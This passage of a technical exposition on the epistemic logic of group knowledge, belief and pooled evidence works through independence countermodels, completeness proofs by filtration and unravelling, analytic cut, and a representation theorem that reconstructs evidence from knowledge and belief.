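Dos Santos Gomes accordingly describes the new axioms as replacing monotonicity and partly making up for its loss.

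### The axiom does not follow from the others

As with the other two group axioms, we can use pseudo-models to show that CBD is not derivable. Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes give the matching condition on the arrows, which is that from every world s, the group's belief arrows and every member's knowledge arrows reach some common world w. Suppose this holds and each member i knows φ_i at s. Then all the φ_i are true at w, so the group does not believe at s that at least one of them is false. Now suppose some s has no such w, and let p_i be true exactly at the worlds that member i's knowledge arrows reach from s. Then at s each member i knows p_i, but the group believes that at least one of the p_i is false.

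The condition can fail with only two worlds, s and t. Let p be true only at s.

| From | Each member's knowledge arrows lead to | The group's knowledge arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|
| s | s | s, t |
| t | s, t | t |

All the members' belief arrows lead to s, and all the group's belief arrows lead to t. At s each member knows p, while the group believes ¬p, so CBD fails. The other axioms hold for every formula:

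- Stalnaker's axioms hold because every knowledge relation is reflexive and transitive, and the belief arrows lead to its one final world.
- Super-introspection holds because each member has the same beliefs at both worlds.
- Weak monotonicity holds at s because anything a member knows there is true at s, and anything the group believes is true at t. If both apply to φ, then φ is true at both worlds and the group knows it. At t the group knows everything it believes.

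In this model, even the simple law K_i φ → ¬B_A ¬φ fails. Adding only that law is not enough to derive the general axiom, as a model with three worlds and two agents shows. Weak monotonicity is different, since we derived the version for distributed knowledge from the version for one member.

| From | a's knowledge arrows lead to | b's knowledge arrows lead to | The pair's knowledge arrows lead to |
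|---|---|---|---|
| s | s, u | s, v | s, u, v |
| u | u | u, v | u, v |
| v | u, v | v | u, v |

From every world, a's belief arrows lead to u, b's lead to v, and the pair's lead to both u and v. Let p be true at s and u, and q at s and v. At s, a knows p and b knows q, but the pair believes ¬(p ∧ q) because q is false at u and p is false at v, so CBD fails.

The simple law holds, however, because each agent's knowledge arrows from each of the three worlds reach u or v, both of which the pair considers possible. The pair therefore never believes that something a single member knows is false. Stalnaker's axioms and super-introspection hold for the same reasons as before, except that the pair's knowledge arrows end in the cluster {u, v} instead of a single world. Weak monotonicity holds because the pair's only knowledge arrow that is not also a belief arrow goes from s to itself, and whatever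 a member knows at s is true there.

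## Proving completeness for pooled evidence

The three group axioms are valid, and none of them follows from the others. We still need a completeness proof to show that no laws are missing. Baltag and colleagues first prove completeness for the operators of hard and soft group evidence, then use that result for knowledge and belief. Group evidence pools information by intersection, as distributed knowledge does, so the proof has to deal with a problem already known from distributed knowledge.

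### The intersection problem

If φ is not a theorem, then ¬φ is consistent, meaning that the axioms do not refute it. A completeness proof must find a model where ¬φ is true at some world. The usual method builds a single canonical model whose worlds are the maximal consistent sets, which are consistent sets of formulas that become inconsistent if we add any other formula. Agent a has an arrow from Γ to Δ if Δ contains ψ whenever Γ contains K_a ψ. By the Truth Lemma, a formula is true at Γ exactly when it belongs to Γ. Every consistent formula, including ¬φ, belongs to some maximal consistent set, so it is true at that world.

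We can define an arrow for a group in the same way, with D_I in place of K_a. By group monotonicity, every arrow of the group is also an arrow of each member. But the members may share an arrow that the group lacks, in which case the group's relation is smaller than the intersection of the members' relations. For this reason, *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) restricts the Truth Lemma for the canonical model to languages without common or distributed knowledge.

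The four-world model in which two agents know exactly the same formulas, but have distributed knowledge of q, gives an example. Recall that x1 and x2, where q is true, satisfy the same formulas, as do z1 and z2, where q is false. At x1, a cannot rule out z1 and b cannot rule out z2. Let x be the set of formulas true at x1, and z the set of formulas true at z1. Both are worlds of the canonical model, where:

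- a has an arrow from x to z, because whatever a knows at x1 is true at z1.
- b has an arrow from x to z, because whatever b knows at x1 is true at z2.
- The pair has no arrow from x to z, because x contains D_ab q and z does not contain q.

If we interpret D_ab by the intersection of the two agents' accessibility relations, D_ab q belongs to x but is false at x, so the Truth Lemma fails.

We cannot repair this with another axiom, because no modal formula defines intersection. Suppose a structure has just two worlds, x and z, and a and b each link x to z but the pair links each world only to itself. If we map the four-world model onto this structure by sending x1 and x2 to x, and z1 and z2 to z, the arrows of a, b and the pair all match. Whichever atoms we make true at x and z, we can copy them to the four worlds, and every formula then has the same truth value at x as at x1. The pair's relation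 in the four-world model is the intersection, so every law that holds in all genuine models also holds in the two-world structure and cannot rule it out.

### How the classical proofs get round it

The classical proofs therefore use such structures as pseudo-models and turn them into genuine models by unravelling and folding, as in the proof for distributed belief. *Analytic Cut in Epistemic Logics with Distributed Knowledge* (Murai, Liu and Sano, 2026) lists where to find the proofs. Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi sketch one in their textbook for members who satisfy only the closure principles, and Jelle Gerbrandy sketches one in his 1999 dissertation for members with positive and negative introspection. Wáng and Ågotnes gave detailed proofs for S5 in 2013 and later for KD45.

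In *Simpler completeness proofs for modal logics with intersection*, Wáng and Ågotnes (2020) describe unravelling and folding as cumbersome to adapt to new logics, and instead build the tree directly. Each world of their model is a finite path of maximal consistent sets, with each step labelled by a group. In the S5 version, agent i cannot tell two paths apart if they share an initial part and every later step on both paths has a label that includes i. A formula is true at a path exactly when it belongs to the path's last set. The method yields strong completeness for six logics, including S4 and S5. With finite sets of formulas, it also works for languages with common knowledge.

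The problem also affects logics that combine distributed knowledge with other notions. In *Distributed Knowing How*, Liu and Wang (2025) study what a group knows how to do together, such as moving a couch that nobody can move alone. Their completeness proof unravels both the agents' relations and the transitions that actions cause. In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, Naumov and Tao (2018) had to change an earlier construction significantly when they added distributed knowledge to a logic of blame.

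### The axioms for group evidence

The system of Baltag and colleagues has four sets of axioms, which hold for all groups I and J:

| Axioms | Formulas | Why they are valid |
|---|---|---|
| S4 for soft evidence | □_I φ → φ and □_I φ → □_I □_I φ, with closure | □_I is an interior operator |
| S5 for hard evidence | [∀]_I φ → φ and ¬[∀]_I φ → [∀]_I ¬[∀]_I φ, with closure | The group's cells form a partition |
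| Monotonicity | □_J φ → □_I φ and [∀]_J φ → [∀]_I φ, if J is part of I | A larger group has all the evidence of a smaller one |
| Inclusion | [∀]_I φ → □_I φ | Every cell is an open set |

Apart from inclusion, these are the usual axioms for distributed knowledge, stated once for S4 and once for S5. Justification appears only in the definitions of B_I and K_I in terms of evidence, not in the axioms. Because the system is complete, we can prove every valid law of group knowledge and belief in it, as long as we write the law in terms of evidence. Completeness does not establish which axioms suffice if K and B are the only operators.

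### Finite pseudo-models

A pseudo-model for group evidence has two relations for each group. Soft arrows, which interpret □_I, are reflexive and transitive. Hard links, which interpret [∀]_I, form an equivalence relation. There are two further conditions:

- A larger group's soft arrows are among those of every group inside it, and the same holds for hard links. This matches monotonicity.
- Every soft arrow of a group is also one of its hard links. This matches inclusion.

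To prove completeness for pseudo-models, we start from a consistent formula φ₀ and use filtration to build a model for that formula alone. The worlds of this model are sets of formulas from a finite set Φ, the closure of φ₀. The closure contains φ₀, its subformulas and their negations, along with some formulas that the proof needs later. For example, if □_J ψ is in Φ, so is □_I ψ for every group I that includes J, and if [∀]_I ψ is in Φ, so are □_I [∀]_I ψ and □_I ¬[∀]_I ψ.

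The worlds are the maximal consistent subsets of Φ. A set with |Φ| members has 2^|Φ| subsets, so there are at most 2^|Φ| worlds. The relations are as follows:

- Group I has a soft arrow from T to W if every formula □_J ψ in T is also in W, for every group J inside I.
- Group I has a hard link between T and W if they contain the same formulas [∀]_J ψ, for every group J inside I.

Both definitions quantify over all subgroups of I, so enlarging a group can only remove arrows and links. The extra formulas in Φ ensure that every soft arrow is also a hard link. Suppose I has a soft arrow from T to W, and T contains [∀]_J ψ. Since [∀]_J ψ → □_J [∀]_J ψ is provable from the axioms, T contains □_J [∀]_J ψ. Then W also contains □_J [∀]_J ψ, and since evidence operators are truthful, W contains [∀]_J ψ. If T contains ¬[∀]_J ψ, the same argument works with □_J ¬[∀]_J ψ.

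The Truth Lemma now holds for every formula in Φ. If T contains □_I ψ, so does every W that I's soft arrows reach from T, and W therefore contains ψ. For the converse, suppose that □_I ψ is in Φ but not in T. We need a W that a soft arrow reaches from T and that does not contain ψ:

1. Collect all the formulas □_J χ in T with J inside I, and add ¬ψ.
2. If this collection were inconsistent, the formulas □_J χ would together imply ψ.
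3. Positive introspection and monotonicity turn each □_J χ into □_I □_J χ. So T would imply □_I ψ, which it does not.
4. The collection is therefore consistent, and we can extend it to a maximal consistent subset W of Φ.

The argument for [∀]_I is similar, except that the collection also includes the formulas ¬[∀]_J χ in T.

Filtration also makes the logic decidable. To test whether φ is a theorem, we compute the closure Φ of ¬φ and check every pseudo-model with at most 2^|Φ| worlds. The formula φ is a theorem exactly when none of them has a world where ¬φ is true.

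The bound is loose. With two agents, the closure of □_a p consists of the six formulas p, □_a p, □_ab p and their negations, so the bound is 64 worlds. But only four maximal sets are consistent, because □_a p implies □_ab p, which implies p. The search shows that the logic is decidable, but it quickly becomes impractical for larger formulas and more agents, because each □_J ψ adds a formula for every group that contains J.

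### Unravelling a pseudo-model into a tree

The next part of the proof restores intersection. Let s₀ be a world of the pseudo-model where φ₀ is true. A history is a finite route from s₀ in which each step follows a soft arrow or a hard link of some group. For each step, the history records its kind, the group and the next world. The histories are the worlds of the new model, and the same atoms are true at a history as at its last world.

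The histories form a tree, because each one extends exactly one shorter history by a single step. There is therefore exactly one path between any two histories that never doubles back. We define the new relations by the labels on that path:

- Group I has a soft arrow from h to h′ if the path only adds steps to h, and every step is a soft one whose group contains I.
- Group I has a hard link between h and h′ if every step on the path, in either direction and of either kind, has a group that contains I.

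These relations satisfy intersection for the same reason as in the proof for distributed belief. If two agents share an arrow or link between h and h′, every label on the only path between h and h′ contains both agents.

The two-world structure from the start of the section is a small example. Call its worlds s and t, and let p be true only at s. The relations of agents a and b each link s to t, while the pair's relation links each world only to itself. Suppose the agents have only hard evidence, so that soft arrows and hard links coincide. At s, the pair has hard evidence for p but neither agent does. If we replaced the pair's relation with the intersection of the agents' relations, it would link s to t, and the pair would lose its evidence for p.

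We now unravel from s, writing s·a·t for the history that goes from s to t by a's link.

| Two histories | Labels on the path between them | Who links them |
|---|---|---|
| s and s·a·t | a | a only |
| s and s·b·t | b | b only |
| s·a·t and s·b·t | a, b | nobody |
| s and s·a·t·b·s | a, b | nobody |

The world t now has an a-copy and a b-copy. The histories that both agents link to the root use only steps with the pair's label, such as s·ab·s, and they all end at s, where p is true. So at the root the pair has hard evidence for p, while a still lacks it because of s·a·t and b lacks it because of s·b·t.

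The tree is infinite because a route can go back and forth between s and t forever. The histories whose labels alternate between a and b form an endless line of copies of s and t. Closing this line into a circle of four worlds gives the model we started from, so a finite model is enough in this case. The general construction is not designed to produce a finite model, and the decision procedure does not need one because it searches through pseudo-models.

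### Why the tree satisfies the same formulas

The map that sends each history to its last world preserves the truth of every formula. Logicians call such a map a p-morphism, and it must meet three conditions:

1. A history and its last world satisfy the same atoms, which holds by definition.
2. If a group has a soft arrow or hard link between two histories, it has one between their last worlds. For a single step, the label may be a larger group than I, but a larger group's arrows are also I's arrows. For longer paths, we combine the steps by transitivity. Hard links may also use soft steps and backward steps, which is allowed because soft arrows are hard links and hard links are symmetric.
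3. If a group has a soft arrow or hard link from the last world of h to some world s′, it has one from h to a history that ends at s′. We get this history by adding that step to h.

Induction on the length of formulas shows that a formula is true at a history exactly when it is true at the history's last world. Since φ₀ is true at s₀, it is also true at the root of the tree. This argument requires every condition on pseudo-models but does not require intersection.

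Baltag and colleagues state weak completeness because filtration handles one formula at a time. But unravelling does not require a finite pseudo-model, so we could start from the pseudo-model of all maximal consistent sets in the full language and prove strong completeness in the same way. We would then lose the size bound that gives decidability.

### From arrows back to open sets

The theorem is about partitions and topologies, so we convert the tree's relations into them. Let each agent's cells be the classes of worlds that the agent's hard links connect, and let a set be open for the agent if none of the agent's soft arrows leads out of it. Cells are then open, because soft arrows never leave a cell. The smallest open set around a world x consists of the worlds that the agent's soft arrows reach from x. The agent therefore has true evidence for φ at x exactly when φ is true at all those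 worlds, which is the truth condition for □_i φ in the tree.

For a group, the smallest open set around x in the pooled topology is the intersection of the members' smallest open sets. These are the worlds that all the members' soft arrows reach, so the tree's group relations and the pooled topology agree. The murder trial shows the calculation:

| World | Alice's smallest open set | Bob's smallest open set | The pair's |
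|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | {w1, w2, w3, w4} | {w1} | {w1} |
| w2 | {w2, w4} | {w1, w2} | {w2} |
| w3 | {w3, w4} | {w1, w3} | {w3} |
| w4 | {w4} | {w1, w2, w3, w4} | {w4} |

This step requires a finite number of agents, because a topology guarantees only that finite intersections of open sets are open.

Every topology that comes from arrows has a smallest open set around each world, which makes it an Alexandroff topology. Every finite topology is Alexandroff, but some infinite ones are not. For example, if an agent can measure a length to any precision short of perfect, each piece of evidence around the true value contains a narrower one, so none is smallest. The axioms are sound for all topological evidence models, and any formula they do not prove fails in an Alexandroff model. They are therefore complete with or without the non-Alexandroff models, and the language of group evidence has the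 same valid laws in both cases.

### Proofs with analytic cut

Completeness guarantees that every valid formula has a proof, but it does not restrict which formulas the proof may contain. In an axiomatic proof, we may infer ψ from φ and φ → ψ for any formula φ, so there is no obvious limit on the formulas a proof search must consider.

Sequent systems give more control over which formulas appear in a proof. A sequent Γ ⇒ Δ means that if all the formulas in Γ are true, at least one formula in Δ is true. Most rules build a formula out of its parts. The exception is the cut rule, which proves a sequent using an intermediate formula that does not carry over to the conclusion. If we can eliminate cuts, every provable sequent has a proof that uses only subformulas of the formulas in that sequent.

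Murai and colleagues show that cut elimination fails for distributed knowledge when the members satisfy S5, KD45, or K45, which is KD45 without consistency. The failure for KD45 and K45 is surprising, because their systems for individual agents do not need the cut rule. The counterexample is the sequent

⇒ D_a ¬D_a p, D_ab p

where D_a is the knowledge or belief of a alone. In the case of knowledge, it says that either a knows that she does not know p, or the pair knows p. The natural proof considers whether a knows p. If she does, the pair knows it by monotonicity, and if she does not, she knows this by negative introspection. The formula D_a p serves as the intermediate step, and no proof avoids a cut.

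In this proof, the cut formula D_a p is a subformula of the conclusion. Murai and colleagues call such a cut analytic, and prove that analytic cuts are always enough for these three logics. They show that if a sequent has no proof with analytic cuts, it fails in a finite pseudo-model built from its subformulas. A search for a proof therefore needs to consider only finitely many formulas.

Analytic cut also yields Craig interpolation. If φ → ψ is a theorem, there is a formula χ such that φ → χ and χ → ψ are theorems, and χ contains only atoms and agents that occur in both φ and ψ. For example, K_a(p ∧ r) implies D_ab(p ∨ q), and K_a p is an interpolant that omits r, q and b, which the inference doesn't need.

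These results cover logics with one relation per agent. Group evidence has two, an S4 relation and an S5 relation, connected by inclusion. An earlier sequent system for distributed knowledge among S4 members needs no cuts, and the S5 system needs only analytic cuts. A combined system with analytic cut therefore seems plausible, but the existing proofs do not establish it.

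## Proving completeness for group knowledge and belief

The logic of group evidence can prove every valid law of group knowledge and belief if we write the law in terms of evidence. Baltag and colleagues also study a system whose axioms mention only knowledge and belief, with operators K_i and B_i for each agent i, and K_A and B_A for the group A of all agents. Its axioms are Stalnaker's axioms for each agent and for A, together with the three group axioms. Baltag and colleagues prove that this system is sound and weakly complete for topological evidence models, and that the logic is decidable. Soundness holds because all the axioms are valid, as we have seen. Completeness is harder to prove because we have to find evidence that explains what the agents know and believe.

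### The full system

In the table, the agents are 1, …, n, i is any agent, and α is any agent or A. The last column gives the matching condition on arrows. "Knowledge arrow" and "belief arrow" mean α's arrows unless the table names someone else.

| Axiom | Formula | Condition on the arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness of knowledge (T) | K_α φ → φ | Every world has a knowledge arrow to itself |
| Positive introspection (KK) | K_α φ → K_α K_α φ | If knowledge arrows lead from s to t and from t to u, one leads from s to u |
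| Consistency of beliefs (CB) | B_α φ → ¬B_α ¬φ | Every world has an outgoing belief arrow |
| Strong positive introspection (SPI) | B_α φ → K_α B_α φ | If a knowledge arrow leads from s to t and a belief arrow from t to u, a belief arrow leads from s to u |
| Strong negative introspection (SNI) | ¬B_α φ → K_α ¬B_α φ | If a knowledge arrow leads from s to t and a belief arrow from s to u, a belief arrow leads from t to u |
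| Knowledge implies belief (KB) | K_α φ → B_α φ | Every belief arrow is a knowledge arrow |
| Full belief (FB) | B_α φ → B_α K_α φ | If a belief arrow leads from s to t and a knowledge arrow from t to u, a belief arrow leads from s to u |
| Super-introspection (SI) | B_i φ → K_A B_i φ | If A has a knowledge arrow from s to t, i's belief arrows lead to the same worlds from s as from t |
| Weak monotonicity (WM) | (K_i φ ∧ B_A φ) → K_A φ | Every knowledge arrow of A is also a belief arrow of A or a knowledge arrow of i |
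| Consistency of group belief with distributed knowledge (CBD) | (K_1 φ_1 ∧ … ∧ K_n φ_n) → ¬B_A ¬(φ_1 ∧ … ∧ φ_n) | From every world, A's belief arrows and every member's knowledge arrows reach some common world |

The system also contains the propositional tautologies, closure of K_α and B_α under logical consequence, and two rules. From φ and φ → ψ we may infer ψ, and from a theorem φ we may infer K_α φ and B_α φ.

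Together, the conditions for SPI and SNI require that whenever α has a knowledge arrow from s to t, α's belief arrows lead to the same worlds from s as from t. The condition for SI is the same, except that the knowledge arrow belongs to the group and the belief arrows to a member. The transitive and Euclidean properties of belief need no separate rows because they follow from SPI, SNI and KB.

A pseudo-model for knowledge and belief is a set of worlds with arrows that satisfy all these conditions. The group A has its own knowledge and belief arrows, which need not come from anybody's evidence. The models used to show that the three group axioms are independent were pseudo-models, except that each violated one condition.

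### The canonical model

Completeness for pseudo-models again uses the canonical model of maximal consistent sets. There is a knowledge arrow for α from S to T if T contains φ whenever S contains K_α φ. Belief arrows are defined the same way, with B_α in place of K_α. We must show that these arrows satisfy every condition in the table. The checks for Stalnaker's axioms are standard, and Baltag and colleagues omit them. They also omit the checks for the group axioms, which dos Santos Gomes gives.

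For super-introspection, suppose that A has a knowledge arrow from S to T. If S contains B_i φ, it also contains K_A B_i φ, so T contains B_i φ. If S does not contain B_i φ, it contains ¬B_i φ and, by the negative form of super-introspection, K_A ¬B_i φ, so T contains ¬B_i φ. S and T therefore contain the same formulas of the form B_i φ, so i's belief arrows lead to the same worlds from both.

For weak monotonicity, suppose that a knowledge arrow of A leads from S to T, but that it is neither a belief arrow of A nor a knowledge arrow of i:

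1. Since i has no knowledge arrow from S to T, S contains some K_i φ such that φ is not in T.
2. Since A has no belief arrow from S to T, S contains some B_A ψ such that ψ is not in T.
3. Both φ and ψ imply φ ∨ ψ, so S contains K_i(φ ∨ ψ) and B_A(φ ∨ ψ).
4. By weak monotonicity, S contains K_A(φ ∨ ψ), so T contains φ ∨ ψ.
5. A maximal consistent set that contains φ ∨ ψ contains φ or ψ, but T contains neither.

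The disjunction is needed because the axiom applies only when the member's knowledge and the group's belief concern the same formula.

For CBD, take any world S. We need a maximal consistent set W that A's belief arrows and all the members' knowledge arrows reach from S. Such a set must contain every φ that some member knows at S and every ψ that the group believes at S. If the collection of all these formulas is consistent, we can extend it to a W of the right kind. To show that it is:

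1. Suppose the collection is inconsistent. Then some finite part of it is too. Let φ_i be the conjunction of the formulas in this part that come from member i's knowledge, or a tautology if there are none. Let ψ be the conjunction of those that come from the group's beliefs.
2. By closure, S contains K_i φ_i for each i, and B_A ψ.
3. Since the formulas are inconsistent, ψ → ¬(φ_1 ∧ … ∧ φ_n) is a theorem. So S contains B_A ¬(φ_1 ∧ … ∧ φ_n).
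4. By CBD, S also contains ¬B_A ¬(φ_1 ∧ … ∧ φ_n), which is impossible.

Dos Santos Gomes cites weak monotonicity at step 4, but this must be a slip, since the formula there is an instance of CBD. The proof shows why CBD has a separate formula for each member. The simpler law K_i φ → ¬B_A ¬φ would give, for each member, a world that fits that member's knowledge and the group's beliefs, but these worlds could differ between members.

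By the usual Truth Lemma, every consistent formula is therefore true somewhere in a pseudo-model.

### Why the proof goes back to evidence

For distributed knowledge, the remaining task would be to turn the group's relation into the intersection of the members' relations. That would be a mistake here, because the members' knowledge does not determine the group's. Let p be false at u and true at v, and consider these arrows:

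| From | Each member's knowledge arrows lead to | The group's knowledge arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|
| u | u, v | u, v |
| v | v | u, v |

The members' belief arrows lead to v, and the group's arrows lead to both worlds. All ten conditions hold. At v every member knows p, but the group has no opinion on it, as in the murder trial. If we gave the group the same arrows as its members, the conditions would still hold, but the group would know p at v. Real evidence can produce either situation, so any calculation of the group's arrows from the members' arrows alone would get one of these cases wrong.

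Evidence does combine by intersection, and the previous completeness proof turns any pseudo-model for group evidence into a topological evidence model. So Baltag and colleagues reconstruct evidence from knowledge and belief, then apply that proof. They call the central step a representation theorem because it represents a pseudo-model for group knowledge and belief as a pseudo-model for group evidence, with the same worlds and the same true formulas about knowledge and belief.

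### Belief looks at maximal worlds

The reconstruction relies on a link between the two kinds of arrow. Call a world w maximal for α if every world that α's knowledge arrows reach from w has a knowledge arrow back to w. Then:

α has a belief arrow from s to w if and only if α has a knowledge arrow from s to w and w is maximal for α.

From left to right:

1. Suppose a belief arrow leads from s to w. By KB it is also a knowledge arrow.
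2. Let v be any world that a knowledge arrow reaches from w. By transitivity, a knowledge arrow leads from s to v.
3. By SNI, α has the same belief arrow to w from v as from s. By KB again, a knowledge arrow leads from v back to w. So w is maximal.

From right to left:

1. Suppose a knowledge arrow leads from s to a maximal world w. By CB, a belief arrow leads from w to some w′.
2. By KB this is a knowledge arrow, and since w is maximal, a knowledge arrow leads back from w′ to w.
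3. By SPI, a belief arrow leads from s to w′. By FB, a belief arrow leads from s to w.

So α believes φ exactly when φ is true at all the maximal worlds that α's knowledge arrows reach. In the three-world model that illustrated Stalnaker's logic, w3 was the only maximal world, so the agent believed whatever was true there.

Since every world has an outgoing belief arrow, every world also has a knowledge arrow to some maximal world. A relation with this property is called max-dense. In a finite model, every reflexive and transitive relation is max-dense, because we cannot keep moving forever to new worlds from which there is no way back. In an infinite model, such a relation may not be max-dense. For example, if the worlds are the natural numbers and each number has an arrow to itself and to every larger number, then no number is maximal.

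### From evidence to knowledge and belief

Suppose we have a pseudo-model for evidence, with soft arrows and hard links for each agent and for A, and suppose all the soft relations are max-dense. Here "maximal" refers to soft arrows. We can then define knowledge and belief arrows directly:

- α has a belief arrow from s to w if α has a hard link between s and w, and w is maximal for α.
- α has a knowledge arrow from s to w if α has a soft arrow or a belief arrow from s to w.

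These arrows give the same truth values as the definitions of belief and knowledge in terms of evidence. B_α φ is defined as [∀]_α ◇_α □_α φ, which is true at s if every world t hard-linked to s has a soft arrow to some world u where □_α φ is true.

Suppose φ is true at every world α's belief arrows reach from s. Take any t hard-linked to s. By max-density, a soft arrow leads from t to some maximal u. Every world that soft arrows reach from u is also maximal and hard-linked to s, so φ is true at all these worlds and therefore □_α φ is true at u. For the converse, suppose B_α φ is true at s, and let t be a maximal world hard-linked to s. A soft arrow leads from t to some u where □_α φ is true. Since t is maximal, a soft arrow leads back from u to t, so φ is true at t.

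The case of knowledge follows because K_α φ is □_α φ ∧ B_α φ and the knowledge arrows are the union of the soft arrows and the belief arrows.

Without max-density, belief may have no arrows. In the earlier example of the agent with the evidence "at least n" for every n, the worlds are the natural numbers, soft arrows lead from each number to itself and to all larger ones, and hard links connect all the numbers. No number makes all her beliefs true, so no belief arrow can exist.

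The murder trial without the love letters shows how the definitions work. Alice and Bob's knowledge arrows are the same as their soft arrows there, but the pair's are not:

| From | Alice's knowledge arrows | Bob's knowledge arrows | The pair's soft arrows | The pair's knowledge arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | w1, w2, w3, w4 | w1, w2 | w1, w2 | w1, w2, w4 |
| w2 | w2, w4 | w1, w2 | w2 | w2, w4 |
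| w3 | w3, w4 | w1, w2, w3, w4 | w3, w4 | w2, w3, w4 |
| w4 | w4 | w1, w2, w3, w4 | w4 | w2, w4 |

The pair's maximal worlds are w2 and w4, so its belief arrows go from every world to those two. Adding these arrows to the soft ones gives the last column. For instance, the pair's knowledge arrows from w1 reach only worlds where Charles is guilty, so the pair knows at w1 that he is guilty.

### Reconstructing the evidence

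The representation theorem goes in the opposite direction. It starts from a pseudo-model for knowledge and belief and defines evidence relations on the same worlds. From here on, "maximal" refers to knowledge arrows again.

- **Hard links.** α has a hard link between s and w if α's knowledge arrows lead from both to some common world.
- **Soft arrows of a member.** These are the member's knowledge arrows.
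- **Soft arrows of the group.** A has a soft arrow from s to w if (1) A and every member have a knowledge arrow from s to w, and (2) if s is maximal for A, then w is s itself.

The hard links can be described more simply: two worlds belong to the same cell exactly when α has the same belief arrows at both, which is an equivalence relation. By SPI and SNI, a knowledge arrow connects only worlds at which α has the same belief arrows. So if knowledge arrows lead from s and w to a common world, α has the same belief arrows at s and w. Conversely, if α has the same belief arrows at s and w, then by CB those arrows lead to at least one world, and by KB knowledge arrows lead there from both s and w. So α's hard evidence, as reconstructed, determines which beliefs α has, but not whether they are true.

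Clause 2 isolates the group's maximal worlds from one another. The worlds u and v show why the construction needs it. Both are maximal for the group, which has belief arrows to both. Every member has a knowledge arrow from u to v, but none has one from v to u. With clause 1 alone, the group would have a soft arrow from u to v and none back. Then only v would be maximal for the group's soft arrows, and the group would believe p, which it originally did not. With clause 2, each world has a soft arrow only to itself, so both remain maximal.

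Most of the conditions on evidence pseudo-models are easy to check. The members' soft arrows are reflexive and transitive because their knowledge arrows are. The group's soft arrows are reflexive because a loop satisfies both clauses. They are also transitive, since the knowledge arrows are transitive, which preserves clause 1, and if s is maximal for A, both steps of a route from s must stay at s. Every soft arrow is a knowledge arrow, so the worlds it joins share a reachable world, which makes it a hard link too. By clause 1, every soft arrow of the group is also a soft arrow of each member.

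### What each group axiom contributes

The rest of the proof depends on the three group axioms, and each is needed at a different point.

Super-introspection ensures that the group has at least as much hard evidence as each member:

1. Suppose A has a hard link between s and w. Then A's knowledge arrows lead from both to some u.
2. By super-introspection, member i has the same belief arrows at s as at u, and the same at w as at u.
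3. So i has the same belief arrows at s and w, which means that i has a hard link between them.

CBD ensures that the group's soft arrows always reach a maximal world. If s is itself maximal for A, its loop is enough. If it is not:

1. By CBD, some world w is reachable from s by a belief arrow of A and by every member's knowledge arrows.
2. The belief arrow is also a knowledge arrow of A, so clause 1 holds. Clause 2 does not apply, because s is not maximal. So A has a soft arrow from s to w.
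3. Since a belief arrow leads to w, w is maximal for A.

The same argument proves that the group's soft arrows and knowledge arrows have the same maximal worlds. If s is maximal for A's knowledge arrows, its only soft arrow leads to itself, so it is maximal for the soft arrows too. If s is not maximal for the knowledge arrows, it has a soft arrow to a world w that is. The only soft arrow from w leads to w, so none leads back to s, and s is not maximal for the soft arrows.

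We can now recover the group's belief arrows as those that lead from s to the maximal worlds hard-linked to s. If A had a belief arrow from s to w, then w is maximal and hard-linked to s. Conversely, suppose w is maximal and hard-linked to s. Knowledge arrows lead from both s and w to some world t, and since w is maximal, one leads from t back to w. So a knowledge arrow leads from s to w, and since w is maximal, this is a belief arrow. The same reasoning works for each member.

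Weak monotonicity lets us rebuild the group's knowledge arrows as its soft arrows and belief arrows taken together. Soft arrows and belief arrows are knowledge arrows by definition and by KB. For the converse:

1. Suppose A has a knowledge arrow from s to w that is not a belief arrow. By weak monotonicity, every member has a knowledge arrow from s to w, so clause 1 holds.
2. If s were maximal for A, w would be maximal too, and the arrow would be a belief arrow after all. So s is not maximal, and clause 2 does not apply.
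3. Hence A has a soft arrow from s to w.

In the trial without the letters, the pair has a knowledge arrow from w1 to w4 but Bob does not. Weak monotonicity permits this because the arrow is one of the pair's belief arrows. If we apply the construction to the knowledge arrows in the table, clause 1 removes exactly such extra arrows, and we get back the pair's original soft arrows.

The models that showed the independence of the group axioms also show how the construction fails without them:

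| Condition that fails | What the construction does to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Super-introspection | The group has a hard link between s and t, but no member does | The members have hard evidence that the group lacks |
| Weak monotonicity | The group loses its knowledge arrow from s to t | The group knows p at s, although it did not before |
| CBD | The group's only soft arrow from s is its loop, so s becomes maximal | The group no longer believes ¬p |

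The new arrows coincide with the old ones when all three conditions hold, so every formula about knowledge and belief keeps its truth value.

### What the reconstruction leaves open

The evidence relations determine the knowledge and belief arrows, but different evidence relations can give the same arrows. Baltag and colleagues mention another version of clause 2, which they did not adopt because it complicates the proof. If s is maximal for A, this version allows a soft arrow from s to w, provided every member also has a knowledge arrow from w back to s.

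Suppose there are two worlds and nobody has any evidence, so that all knowledge and belief arrows lead from each world to both. The alternative clause gives the group soft arrows between the two worlds, so the group has only trivial evidence and suspends judgement. The official clause 2 gives each world a soft arrow only to itself, so the group has a piece of evidence for each world. It again suspends judgement, but this time because the two pieces of evidence contradict each other.

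Both versions satisfy the same formulas about knowledge and belief, so the language cannot express why a group has no opinion. This is a limitation if we want to describe Alice and Bob, whose doubt comes from a conflict. We can express the difference with evidence operators, for example by saying that the group has true evidence for p at one world and for ¬p at another.

### From pseudo-models to open sets

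We can now connect the whole proof. Suppose φ is not a theorem, so that ¬φ is consistent.

1. The formula ¬φ is true at some world of the canonical pseudo-model for knowledge and belief.
2. By the representation theorem, the same worlds form a pseudo-model for evidence, and ¬φ is still true at that world.
3. Unravelling, as in the proof for group evidence, turns this into a tree in which the group's relations are the intersections of its members' relations. The steps need only labels for single agents and for A.
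4. The tree's relations correspond to partitions and topologies, which gives a topological evidence model where ¬φ is true.

So φ is not valid, and every valid formula is a theorem.

The tree built in step 3 has no maximal worlds, because any history can be extended by another soft step and soft arrows never lead back to a shorter history. Belief arrows lead to maximal worlds, so the tree has no belief arrows either. This isn't a problem, because after step 2 we can read B_α φ as an abbreviation for [∀]_α ◇_α □_α φ, and unravelling preserves the truth of all evidence formulas, including this one.

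The tree for the model with u and v is infinite, but we can find a finite model with the same properties by hand. In the evidence pseudo-model, members a and b both have a soft arrow from u to v, but the pair does not, so the pair's soft relation is smaller than the intersection of a's and b's. To remove the shared arrow, we split v into two copies, v_a and v_b. Agent a's soft arrow from u leads to v_a and b's leads to v_b, and every world also has an arrow to itself. Nobody can rule out any world with certainty.

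| | Smallest open set around u | Around v_a | Around v_b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | {u, v_a} | {v_a} | {v_b} |
| b | {u, v_b} | {v_a} | {v_b} |
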